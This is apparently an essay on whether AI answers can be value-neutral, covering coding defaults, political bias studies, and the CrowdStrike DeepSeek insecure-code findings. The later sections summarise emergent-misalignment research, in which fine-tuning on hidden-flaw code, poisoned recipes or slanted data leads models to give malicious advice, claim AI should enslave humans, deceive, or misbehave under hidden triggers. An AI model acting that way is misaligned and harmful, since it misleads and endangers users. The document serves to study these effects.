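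This does not make the selection arbitrary. If a patient asks how to lower their risk this month, a reply about town planning is little use, and one that leaves out exercise is a bad answer. Once the purpose is clear, evidence determines much of what belongs in the reply. The value-free ideal allows this kind of selection. But people often don't state their purpose, so the assistant has to assume one.

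### The choices in one debugging reply

A programmer sends an assistant a Python function and writes, "This crashes for some customers. Please fix it." Like the code in the earlier review, the function averages the prices of a customer's orders and divides by zero when the customer has no orders. But this version also inserts the name the customer typed directly into a database command, so an attacker could enter a command of their own.

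| Choice | What the request settles | What it leaves to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the crash | The function must stop crashing | Whether to return zero, return nothing or show a message |
| Symptom or cause | Very little, since "fix it" could mean either | Whether to ask why these customers have no orders |
| Input checks | Nothing | Whether to reject blank or unusual names |
| The security flaw | Nothing explicit | Whether to mention it, repair it, do both or do neither |
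| Library | The language, because the code is in Python | Whether to add ready-made code from elsewhere |
| Speed or readability | Nothing | Which to favour if they conflict |

The missing orders might be the real fault. Perhaps another program loses the orders of anyone with an accent in their name. Returning zero would then stop the crash but hide the loss. If the shop opens in ten minutes, though, the programmer may want that fix now and be happy to look for the cause later.

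Input checks can also favor one goal over another. A rule that accepts only the letters A to Z would block many attacks but also reject customers named O'Brien or Muñoz. A looser rule would accept them, but the rest of the code would have to provide more of the protection.

The most serious of these choices is how to handle the security flaw. If the assistant repairs it without comment, the programmer may make the same mistake in the next function. Explaining the flaw makes the reply longer, and a programmer who copies the repaired code and closes the window will miss a warning that comes at the end. Changing only the line that crashes does what the programmer literally asked and leaves less new code to check, but the shop's customers are still exposed.

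When a request for code doesn't mention security, the assistant has to make an assumption about whether the programmer wants it. It is reasonable to assume they do, because almost every programmer wants secure code, and with that assumption the request could be said to settle more than the table allows. *SEEK* (2026), which presents a method for generating safer code, describes it as a basic limitation of code generation that an ordinary request may specify only what a program should do, so the model has to infer which weaknesses to avoid. In its example, a model wrote a program that did what the prompt asked, but passed text to the computer's command shell in a way that would let an attacker run commands.

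Some tests now measure what models do when a request does not mention security. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) takes real projects from just before a known flaw was fixed, removes the code that contained the flaw, and asks a model to write the missing part, without indicating that the task involves security. The researchers then run the project's ordinary tests and attack the new code. One of the four possible results is "correct but exploitable", meaning that the code passes every test but the attack succeeds. A benchmark that ran only the ordinary tests would give this code full marks, so whoever chooses the tests also decides whether a danger the prompt doesn't mention affects the score.

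### Default libraries and languages

Programmers often don't specify which library, or package of ready-made code, a model should use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks, three times each, with a prompt that told them to use an external library but did not name one. All eight most often used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which are popular for data analysis. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads.

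Each reference solution also reflects somebody's choice of library, so these departures from it are not necessarily mistakes. The instruction to use an external library could have encouraged the use of unnecessary libraries, but Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they varied the wording.

In a second experiment, the researchers picked five kinds of project for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly, and asked each model to start each one 100 times. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No response used Rust, a language designed for speed and for avoiding certain memory errors.

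The researchers also asked the models to rank the best languages for each project. Only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language that the model mostly used. So a user who asked for advice would often have got a different language from a user who just asked for the program. Testers who look for a model's values only in its advice would miss the default in its code.

Python may be a good default for a beginner who wants something working tonight, because it is easy to read and there is plenty of help, but it suits a trading firm much less well. A default can also affect people outside the conversation. For web servers, 88% of responses used Flask, a library from 2010, and 9% used the newer FastAPI, even though FastAPI's following was growing faster on the code-sharing site GitHub. If many programmers accept the default, it will be harder for newer libraries to gain users, and later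 models will learn from code that uses the older ones even more.

The models in this study are now old. Twist and colleagues mention early evidence, from a 2026 study by Twist and Zhang, that coding agents working inside real projects use more varied libraries and are more disciplined about adding new ones. This is plausible because an existing project already determines many of the choices that a one-line request leaves open.

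### Describing people in politics

Selection matters more obviously when the subject is political. A description of Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance, could open with the surveillance he revealed or with the criminal charges against him. Both openings would be accurate, but most readers would think better of him after the first.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, studied such descriptions of 3,991 politically relevant people from 19 models, using up to six languages per model. They did not ask for opinions in the prompt. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the model that had written it and asked it to rate how positively the description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. They also compared the descriptions with Wikipedia summaries to check that the model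 had identified the person correctly.

Western models gave relatively high scores to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The researchers compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty.

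Each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could have written the same text and scored it differently. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that each score reflects both the description and the rating. Having one set of judges rate all the descriptions would show how much of the difference in scores comes from what the models wrote.

Buyl and colleagues do not treat any of the models as a neutral baseline. Tijl De Bie, a co-author of the study, explained why in an interview for Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026). He said that a model can present several viewpoints but will always have to make "subjective choices as to what to emphasize". He added that the effects may be fairly small in isolation. In the study, the researchers suggest that the choice of model may matter less in technical areas such as engineering, but they did not test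 any technical answers.

### Code for a control system in Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike tested technical answers in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which examined DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 settings that were irrelevant to what the code had to do, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs" (a mostly Muslim people in western China). They sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model.

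DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt gave no setting, and 27.2% of the time when it stated that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about 8 percentage points. There were 250 answers for each setting, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate.

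Another language model judged the code. Compared with a human annotator's scores for 85 of the answers, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random errors by the judge would tend to shrink the 8-point difference, not create it. For example, if the judge flagged 91% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones, the true rates would be about 12% and 22%, which are further apart than the measured ones. The judge could have created the difference only if it was more likely to flag code for Tibet, for instance because the word in the program's comments affected its judgments.

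There are better reasons for caution. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about insecure code. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (*Lawfare*, 2025), Uren pointed out that the report gives a vulnerability rate for only one very specific politically sensitive setting, and suspected that the company had picked an especially bad result. With 121 settings, one or two might show a rise this large by chance. But CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, which would be harder to explain by chance.

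The industrial setting, rather than Tibet, may also explain part of the rise. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays an earlier *Washington Post* report on CrowdStrike's tests, 22.8% of the code for industrial control systems in general had flaws. If that figure is comparable, the industrial setting accounts for nearly 4 of the 8 points and Tibet for slightly more than 4. The same report gives a rate of 42.1% for code requested on behalf of the Islamic State.

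An independent attempt to reproduce the result found no noticeable difference with any of four approaches. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes the work, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, with Aditya Singh. They first compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control on 20 tasks, five times each, using a similar judge. They then gave the judge simpler yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. They also checked whether the triggers made DeepSeek-R1 worse at programming in general. Finally, they used 282 tasks from an existing security benchmark that detects flaws with an analysis program instead of a language model.

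This weakens CrowdStrike's claim but does not refute it. The two researchers had no security background, and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. In the researchers' own tests, about 85% of the code was vulnerable even without a trigger. A 43% increase from 85% would exceed 100%, so these tests could not have shown an effect of that size. The fourth approach is the most informative because it did not depend on a language model's judgment of the code. It is still uncertain whether mentioning Tibet makes DeepSeek-R1's code less secure.

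There is also little evidence about later Chinese models. CrowdStrike suggests that other models could have similar biases but reports no results for them. NIST, the US standards institute, has compared how far several models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next, agree with Communist Party talking points, but that comparison did not cover the security of their code.

If the effect is real, nobody could detect it by reading one program. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community. The website had a sign-up form, secure password storage and a page for administrators, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page. A programmer who noticed this would probably think the model had made an ordinary mistake, and would often be right. At CrowdStrike's rates, about 19 of every 27 vulnerable programs for the Tibetan control system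 would have been vulnerable anyway. The difference is in the response policy, and people can detect it only by comparing many answers to requests that are otherwise the same. CrowdStrike did this informally by also asking for a football fan club's website, and found much less severe flaws in it.

### Competence or values

Differences like these need not come from anyone's values. A model may write worse code for Tibet because it was trained on fewer good examples of code that mention Tibet. It may use Python because its training data contain a lot of Python. Tom's Hardware lists limited training material among the possible explanations for CrowdStrike's result, along with deliberate sabotage and an effort to win American customers.

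CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values, as Chinese law requires, may have led it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association may then have affected its code.

Lack of competence cannot fully explain CrowdStrike's results. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. The reasoning before these refusals, which users can read, often included a detailed plan with pieces of code, so the model could evidently do at least part of the task. Similarly, *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 censored them far less often. Some of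 that difference was inevitable because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censors. Still, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain R1's censorship when V3 could answer.

Neither finding explains insecure code, where the model complies but does the work badly. Several comparisons could help to separate the explanations:

| Comparison | Expected if the cause is thin data or weak ability | Expected if the cause is a disposition from post-training |
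|---|---|---|
| Replace Tibet with an equally obscure but uncontroversial place | The code gets worse there too | The code gets worse only for Tibet |
| Ask the model to find and repair the flaws | It often fails | It usually succeeds |
| Test the model before and after post-training | The difference is already there | The difference appears afterwards |
| Test models from other countries | They show a similar difference | They show a smaller difference or none |

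CrowdStrike's list of settings does not allow the first comparison, because none of the places on it (the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and the South China Sea) is both obscure and uncontroversial. Adding Bhutan and an ordinary Chinese province would have taken little work and helped to separate the effect of obscurity from that of politics. The second comparison is less conclusive than the others, because a model can correct a careless habit on request even when the habit has no political source.

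Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made the third comparison for judgments about countries. They tested seven small models, before and after post-training, on disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, so that a model would not seem to favour a country just because it came first.

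Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training, but afterwards its odds of favouring China were about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from its developer's country. With only seven families this could be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, a ranking that is hard to attribute to knowledge of what real countries have done.

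Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) also held the facts fixed in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*. They gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with conflicting national viewpoints, and found that the models favoured some countries' accounts. Changing the country labels on the viewpoints could change a model's response. The viewpoints stayed the same, so ignorance of the events cannot explain that change.

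These results make it more plausible that post-training also affects code, but they do not show that it does. Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether a developer intended a country preference or produced one by accident while training for something else, such as helpfulness. They also cannot rule out that the untrained models already had preferences that the test failed to bring out.

The evidence on the Python default is mixed. The models could often name a more suitable language, so they didn't lack that knowledge. But they might write Rust badly, and working Python could serve the user better than broken Rust. Having the models write the same project in both languages and testing the results would help settle this. Twist and colleagues argue that an even sample of public code would contain a more balanced mix of languages, because Python became the leading language only recently. They infer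 that AI developers probably favour Python when they collect data or during post-training. Few developers publish their training data, so this remains a guess.

Competence and values can also both be part of the explanation. A company that checks the security of its model's code only for American banks and hospitals will probably end up with a model that writes better code for them. The worse code for Tibet would then come from a lack of competence, caused partly by the company's view of which customers mattered, even if no one wished Tibetans any harm. More varied security training would probably fix this gap, whereas a gap that came from political training might persist until the company changed that training.

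## What training on factual answers does to a model's other behaviour

CrowdStrike tested whether a political word in a request could change a model's code. Other researchers have tested the reverse, whether training on technical answers changes how a model responds on politics and ethics. They fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further, on a narrow set of factual or technical answers, and then ask it about unrelated subjects. If those answers carried no values, the training might change how well the model codes or explains economics, but it should not shift the model's behaviour elsewhere in any consistent direction.

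Fine-tuning can also shift a model's behaviour by damaging it so that it rambles, or by giving it a new tone that looks like a new opinion. The most useful experiments therefore compare models trained on closely matched answers.

### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a journal article first released as a preprint in 2025, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The requests never mentioned security, and every answer was code with a security flaw and no warning. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as one would expect.

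The researchers then asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and discarded incoherent ones. The original model never gave misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

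A model trained on secure code for the same requests did not become misaligned, so practice at coding does not explain the broad misalignment of models trained on insecure code. A general loss of caution does not explain it either, because the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misalignment.

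### The same code for a teacher

The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for the flaw, for example to use in teaching. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone cannot explain the 20%. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the assistant's "perceived intent". Hiding a flaw in code for an unsuspecting programmer suggests carelessness or malice, while supplying one to a teacher who asks for it is helpful.

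A small calculation shows how the request could matter so much. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who answer coding questions does not care whether their code harms anyone. These people write insecure code half the time, while everyone else does so 5% of the time, by accident. The odds that a given person is indifferent start at 1 to 99. One insecure answer multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second makes them 100 to 99, a probability of slightly more than half. But if a teacher asks for insecure code, everyone supplies it, so the answer is no evidence about whether the person is indifferent, and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

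A language model can learn this calculation without anyone programming it in, because it learns to predict text and can do this better if it picks up what sort of person is writing.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) found some support for this by comparing the adjustments that the two sets of examples would make to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Examples from the same set tended to push the model in similar directions, while examples from different sets often pushed it in unrelated or opposing directions, even though the code was identical. Giordani subtracted the average adjustment before comparing them, and if that average covered both sets, the subtraction alone would make them look more opposed than they are. Still, the request evidently affects what the model would learn from the code.

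The teaching request does not always prevent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found almost no misalignment on the eight standard questions. When they added to the questions that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes only, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%. A good reason for the insecure code greatly reduced the broader misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 some remained and appeared when the questions resembled the training data.

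Betley and colleagues' experiments do not settle whether good answers are value-neutral, because code with a hidden flaw is a bad answer.

### Economics answers and political views

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. All the answers were in dry academic prose, and an economist could defend them. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set separately. For a question about what a government should tax, the right-leaning answer stressed that taxes on capital discourage investment, the left-leaning answer stressed that wealth is concentrated at the top, and the balanced answer weighed efficiency, fairness and administrative costs.

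They then asked each model about ten other topics, including criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste. A language model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question p, the shift is the difference between the average scores of the fine-tuned model and the original:

Δ(p) = s(p, fine-tuned) − s(p, original)

If the original model averages 0.55 on a question about prison sentences and the fine-tuned model averages 0.25, the shift is −0.30, a move to the right. The shift for a topic is the average of the shifts on its questions.

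The table gives the average shift over the ten topics and the results of two tests of extreme views. The right-wing test has 85 prompts on subjects such as race science, and a judge model scores how extreme the answers are, from 0 to 1. The open questions ask what the model thinks about eight subjects, most of them groups such as immigrants.

| Fine-tuning data | Average shift | Right-wing test | Extreme answers to open questions |
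|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | 0.28 | 28% |
| The same, in an assistant's tone | −0.13 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.19 | 0.17 | 1% |

The right-leaning and left-leaning answers each moved the model in the expected direction on all ten topics. The models' answers to 46 control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The models' scores on a school mathematics test also stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so general damage does not explain the shifts.

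The right-wing test is weaker evidence than it first appears. Right-leaning training raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28, but balanced training raised it just as much. Right-leaning training also raised the score on a matching left-wing test, from 0.11 to 0.31. Many of the prompts push for an extreme answer, so the scores probably partly reflect how readily a model goes along with a prompt.

The open questions avoid this problem because they do not invite an extreme answer. The model with right-leaning training still gave one 28% of the time, often a hostile generalisation about an ethnic group, while the model with balanced training never did. The 28% is imprecise because there were only eight questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 48%.

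Graham and colleagues also rewrote the right-leaning answers in the style of an ordinary assistant, keeping the content. Training on these versions reduced the average shift by more than a third and almost eliminated the extreme answers. GPT-4.1 already writes in that style, so the rewritten answers may have done less to push it into a different character.

Training on balanced answers moved the model slightly to the right. On economics questions held out of the training data, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 and the model trained on balanced answers scored 0.50, the exact middle of the scale. Whether the training removed a bias or introduced one depends on whether bias is measured from the middle of the scale or from the original model.

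A judge with its own political lean could distort all these scores, so the models also chose between a right-leaning and a left-leaning option on 159 questions. After right-leaning training, the model chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, compared with 60% after balanced training and 84% after left-leaning training. The results were less clear for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In the judge's scores, balanced training moved it further right (−0.06) than right-leaning training did (−0.04), though its choices on the 159 questions followed the expected order.

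A defender of neutral answers could object that these answers are not purely factual. The one about taxation makes a recommendation when it says what the best tax "should" do. Graham and colleagues call the answers factually defensible, but they can be that and still be full of evaluations. The objection also applies to answers they modelled on real business uses. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers about workplace policy, written like a consultant's advice, moved it about 90% as far left as training on the left-leaning economics answers did. But those fifty answers openly recommend what an employer should do.

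### Accurate health advice

The health experiments come closer to testing facts alone. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 answers that promoted dietary supplements. Every claim had research support and every dose was within the range studies had tested, but the answers emphasised the evidence that favoured the product and ended by encouraging the user to buy it. The researchers then gave the model 40 messages from imaginary users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up chemotherapy. They scored its replies from 0 for complete agreement with the user to 1 for complete disagreement. After the fine-tuning, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

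Some of the fall may have come from features that the supplement answers share with other sales or business writing, rather than from the model learning to please customers at the expense of their health. Right-leaning answers to practical business and finance questions had nothing to do with health, yet they lowered the score even further, to 0.51. The dry economics answers raised it to 0.82, whichever way they leaned.

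A food-safety comparison separates facts from tone more cleanly. The researchers wrote scientifically accurate answers to 100 questions, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine, with more talk of purity but facts that were meant to stay the same. Training on the plain version raised the pushback score to 0.82, and training on the wellness version lowered it to 0.58, so the difference must come mainly from the wording. This fits the earlier point that evaluation can enter an answer through words like "wholesome" even when every factual claim is correct.

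Here, though, the answers to the control questions about hobbies also shifted. On a scale from rigorous science to credulous wellness culture, training on the plain answers moved them 0.27 towards science, and training on the wellness answers moved them 0.27 towards wellness culture. The judge may have been scoring a style that the model now used for every topic. Pushback is harder to explain this way, because a model can challenge a plan to stop chemotherapy in any style.

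### Why narrow training spreads

According to one explanation, a model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning strengthens one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this with evidence from inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into features, and looked for features that could make it misaligned. The most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

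*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features could also make misaligned models behave almost normally. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, training on insecure code makes a model misaligned because such code is the kind of thing a villain would write.

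Another explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. A model could fit the insecure code by learning to be harmful only when it writes code, or everywhere. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution fits the training data better, is more stable, and uses a distinction that matters more in the text the model first learned from (summarised in *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). This is compatible with the persona explanation, since taking on a character could be the easy general solution.

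Giordani proposes instead that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training, so that the raw model's behaviour returns. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a raw model that had not been through post-training, and it became misaligned after insecure code but not after secure code. Weakened safety training also does not explain why training on matched economics answers moves a model politically left or right, depending on the answers' slant.

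*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the persona explanation. The researchers used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each question was to the training data. In all twelve combinations of model and training data, questions more similar to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance from the training data and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Models that the researchers had simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting the same content as code instead of ordinary conversation also changed the effect considerably.

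This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not make a model adopt a villainous persona in every situation. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models adopt personas at all, because a model could take on a persona mainly in situations that resemble its training. Similarity to the training data also predicts where the bad behaviour will appear, but it does not explain why a model trained only on code would, for example, praise dictators.

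Some of the spread may come from word associations, which are even shallower than a change of character. Graham and colleagues asked their models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork in the road. The original model chose right 44.5% of the time. After training on right-leaning economics answers, it chose right 49% of the time, and after training on left-leaning ones, 36%. Presumably no political outlook favours right turns, so the model seems to have connected the political and physical meanings of "left" and "right".

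Researchers also disagree about what needs explaining, because most studies report a single rate of misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It leaves out questions from the same subject area as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the benchmark reports:

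Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A rise in deception from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

Researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models. Among pairs of these models with the same misalignment rate on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions but raised discrimination by an average of 0.18. Someone who relied on the original questions would have concluded that the insecure code had no wider effect.

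The two most recent models in the study shifted least. Gemma 4 31B shifted by an average of 0.079, mostly from deception, and Qwen3.8 27B by 0.001. Newer models may be more robust, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may instead have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. They consider the cause of emergent misalignment unsettled, partly because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

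### Mixing in ordinary data

Developers post-train assistants on a great variety of examples, never only on insecure code or right-leaning economics. Training on a narrow set alone may change a model's behaviour much more than including the same examples in a normal mixture would. Julian Minder and colleagues, cited by Graham and colleagues, raise this objection and recommend mixing in ordinary data.

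When Graham and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks, the effects became smaller. The left-leaning economics answers still moved GPT-4.1 to the left on all ten topics, but only about half as far. The right-leaning answers had a clear effect on just two topics, the environment and science. Graham and colleagues suggest that the right-leaning answers lost more of their effect because the original model already leaned left.

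Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data can also hide misalignment from a standard test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when they told it to format its answers as Python text. They saw the same pattern after training on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

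Training on harmless examples afterwards helped more. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless examples gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the Python instruction.

The objection is therefore right about the size of the effect, and the rates from narrow training are a poor guide to what a few slanted answers would do in a large training mixture. But a developer cannot assume the effect is gone because it no longer appears on the usual questions. Even training on a mixture with only 5% insecure code left some misalignment when the request resembled the training data.

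### Evidence about the speaker

A shift in a model's behaviour after training does not show that the training answers stated values. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a reader would find no values in the numbers.

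The absence of a shift does not prove that answers are neutral. Domingues and colleagues also trained their models on harmless answers to the same prompts, and the eight behaviours hardly changed. The original models already gave answers much like these, so there was little for them to learn. If those answers reflected a concern for users' safety, training on them would leave that concern unchanged. The experiments detect differences between the outlook the answers suggest and the one the model already has.

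They do support the idea behind the calculation about insecure code. An answer is evidence about the speaker when people with different outlooks would tend to answer differently, and a model can generalise from that evidence to other subjects. Two hundred answers that all stress the costs of taxation are much stronger evidence than one, which is another reason to look at a response policy as well as at single answers. But an answer can be evidence of an outlook without stating it. A doctor who always mentions the cheapest treatment first probably cares what patients can afford, even though each price she gives is a fact.

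## Whether any answer escapes, and whether neutrality comes in degrees

Values can influence an answer through the threshold for asserting it, its wording, its selection of content and its defaults. An answer is value-neutral if values can't influence it in any of these ways. Very short answers to very simple questions are the most likely to meet this condition.

Suppose someone asks for 17 × 24 and the assistant replies "408". The assistant is almost certain to be right, the reply is only a number and omits nothing the user wanted, and everyone who asks means ordinary arithmetic. But an answer is not value-neutral just because it is arithmetic. Language models working without a calculator can make mistakes with long numbers. If a model had only a 90% chance of correctly multiplying two eight-digit numbers, and an engineer needed the result to set a radiation dose, whether the model should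 state it would again depend on the harm an error could do.

A syntax check is a similar case. A user might ask whether `print "hello"` is valid Python. "Valid" here means only that the rules of the language allow the line, though the word can sound like praise. Python 2 accepts the line and Python 3 rejects it, so an assistant that replies "no" assumes that the user has Python 3. That is usually a safe guess, because support for Python 2 ended in 2020, but it would mislead someone who maintains an old hospital system that still runs Python 2. Replying "not in Python 3" avoids the assumption and is only three words longer.

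"Paris" is as neutral an answer to "What's the capital of France?" as "408" was to the earlier question. "What's the capital of Israel?" has the same form but is much harder to answer neutrally. Israeli law names Jerusalem as the capital, and the parliament meets there. Most other countries do not recognise it as Israel's capital and keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv, partly because Palestinians claim East Jerusalem as the capital of their own state. Both sides agree about where the parliament meets but disagree about whether a country's own law is enough to make a city its capital when other people also claim it.

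Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, raises a similar problem about Nagorno-Karabakh, a region over which Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought. She asks whether an assistant's answer about which country the region belongs to should depend on the language of the question.

The table compares six answers. The dose is for the four-year-old, and the last answer is for the programmer whose function crashed when a customer had no orders.

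| Answer | Threshold | Wording | Selection | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "408" | No: no plausible cost of error would justify silence | No: it is a number | No: the number is all the user asked for | No: everyone means ordinary arithmetic |
| "No, that isn't valid Python" | No: running the line settles it | No: "valid" means that the rules allow it | Slightly: it omits how to correct the line | Slightly: it assumes Python 3 |
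| "Paris" | No: it is as certain as "408" | No: nobody disputes that Paris counts as the capital | No: there is no dispute to mention | No: nearly everyone means France today |
| "Jerusalem" | No: the underlying facts are not in doubt | Yes: "capital" implies accepting a disputed claim | Yes: it omits the dispute | Yes: it follows Israeli law over most other countries' position |
| "Five millilitres" | Yes: a wrong dose could harm the child | No: it is a volume | Yes: it omits how many doses a day are safe | Yes: it assumes a strength of syrup |
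| "I've fixed it. It now returns zero." | Yes: someone has to decide how much testing is enough | Yes: "fixed" implies that the new behaviour is what the user wants | Yes: it omits the security flaw | Yes: it returns zero instead of showing a message |

These verdicts are based only on what each answer contains and what could justify it. Counting its causes and effects too would make nearly every answer value-laden. "Jerusalem" and "Five millilitres" fail to be neutral for different reasons. Better medical evidence could make the dose safe to assert, but no further evidence about Israel's parliament would settle whether Jerusalem counts as the capital.

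### If every answer is value-laden

The fact that an assistant could have refused to answer doesn't help a tester tell which answers are value-neutral, because it is true of every answer. One could say that values influenced even "408", since by answering, the assistant acted as if giving out the number would do no harm.

In *Looking beyond values*, Hilligardt (2022) makes a related complaint about the philosophy of science. She argues that not all non-epistemic influences on research are values, unless "value" is defined so broadly that it becomes unmanageable. Drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, she distinguishes social perspectives, opinions and interests, and argues that they call for different remedies. This distinction is useful for assistants too. More varied training data might help if a model overuses Python because its data mostly came from people who use Python,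 but it probably won't help if the model recommends its developer's own products because the developer profits from them.

Two answers in the table, "408" and "Paris", are value-neutral on all four counts, which partly answers the objection. But most of an assistant's replies are much longer than one word, and nearly all of those involve some choice about what to include. "Value-laden" may therefore still be true of almost all ordinary replies.

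Even if every answer were value-laden, the concept would still be useful, just as temperature is worth measuring although every object has one. One can ask how value-laden an answer is, or which values influenced it and whether they should have.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". He was discussing governments, and was a leading critic of the idea that they should be neutral, but his point also applies to answers. For the assertion threshold, the degree of neutrality can be quantified.

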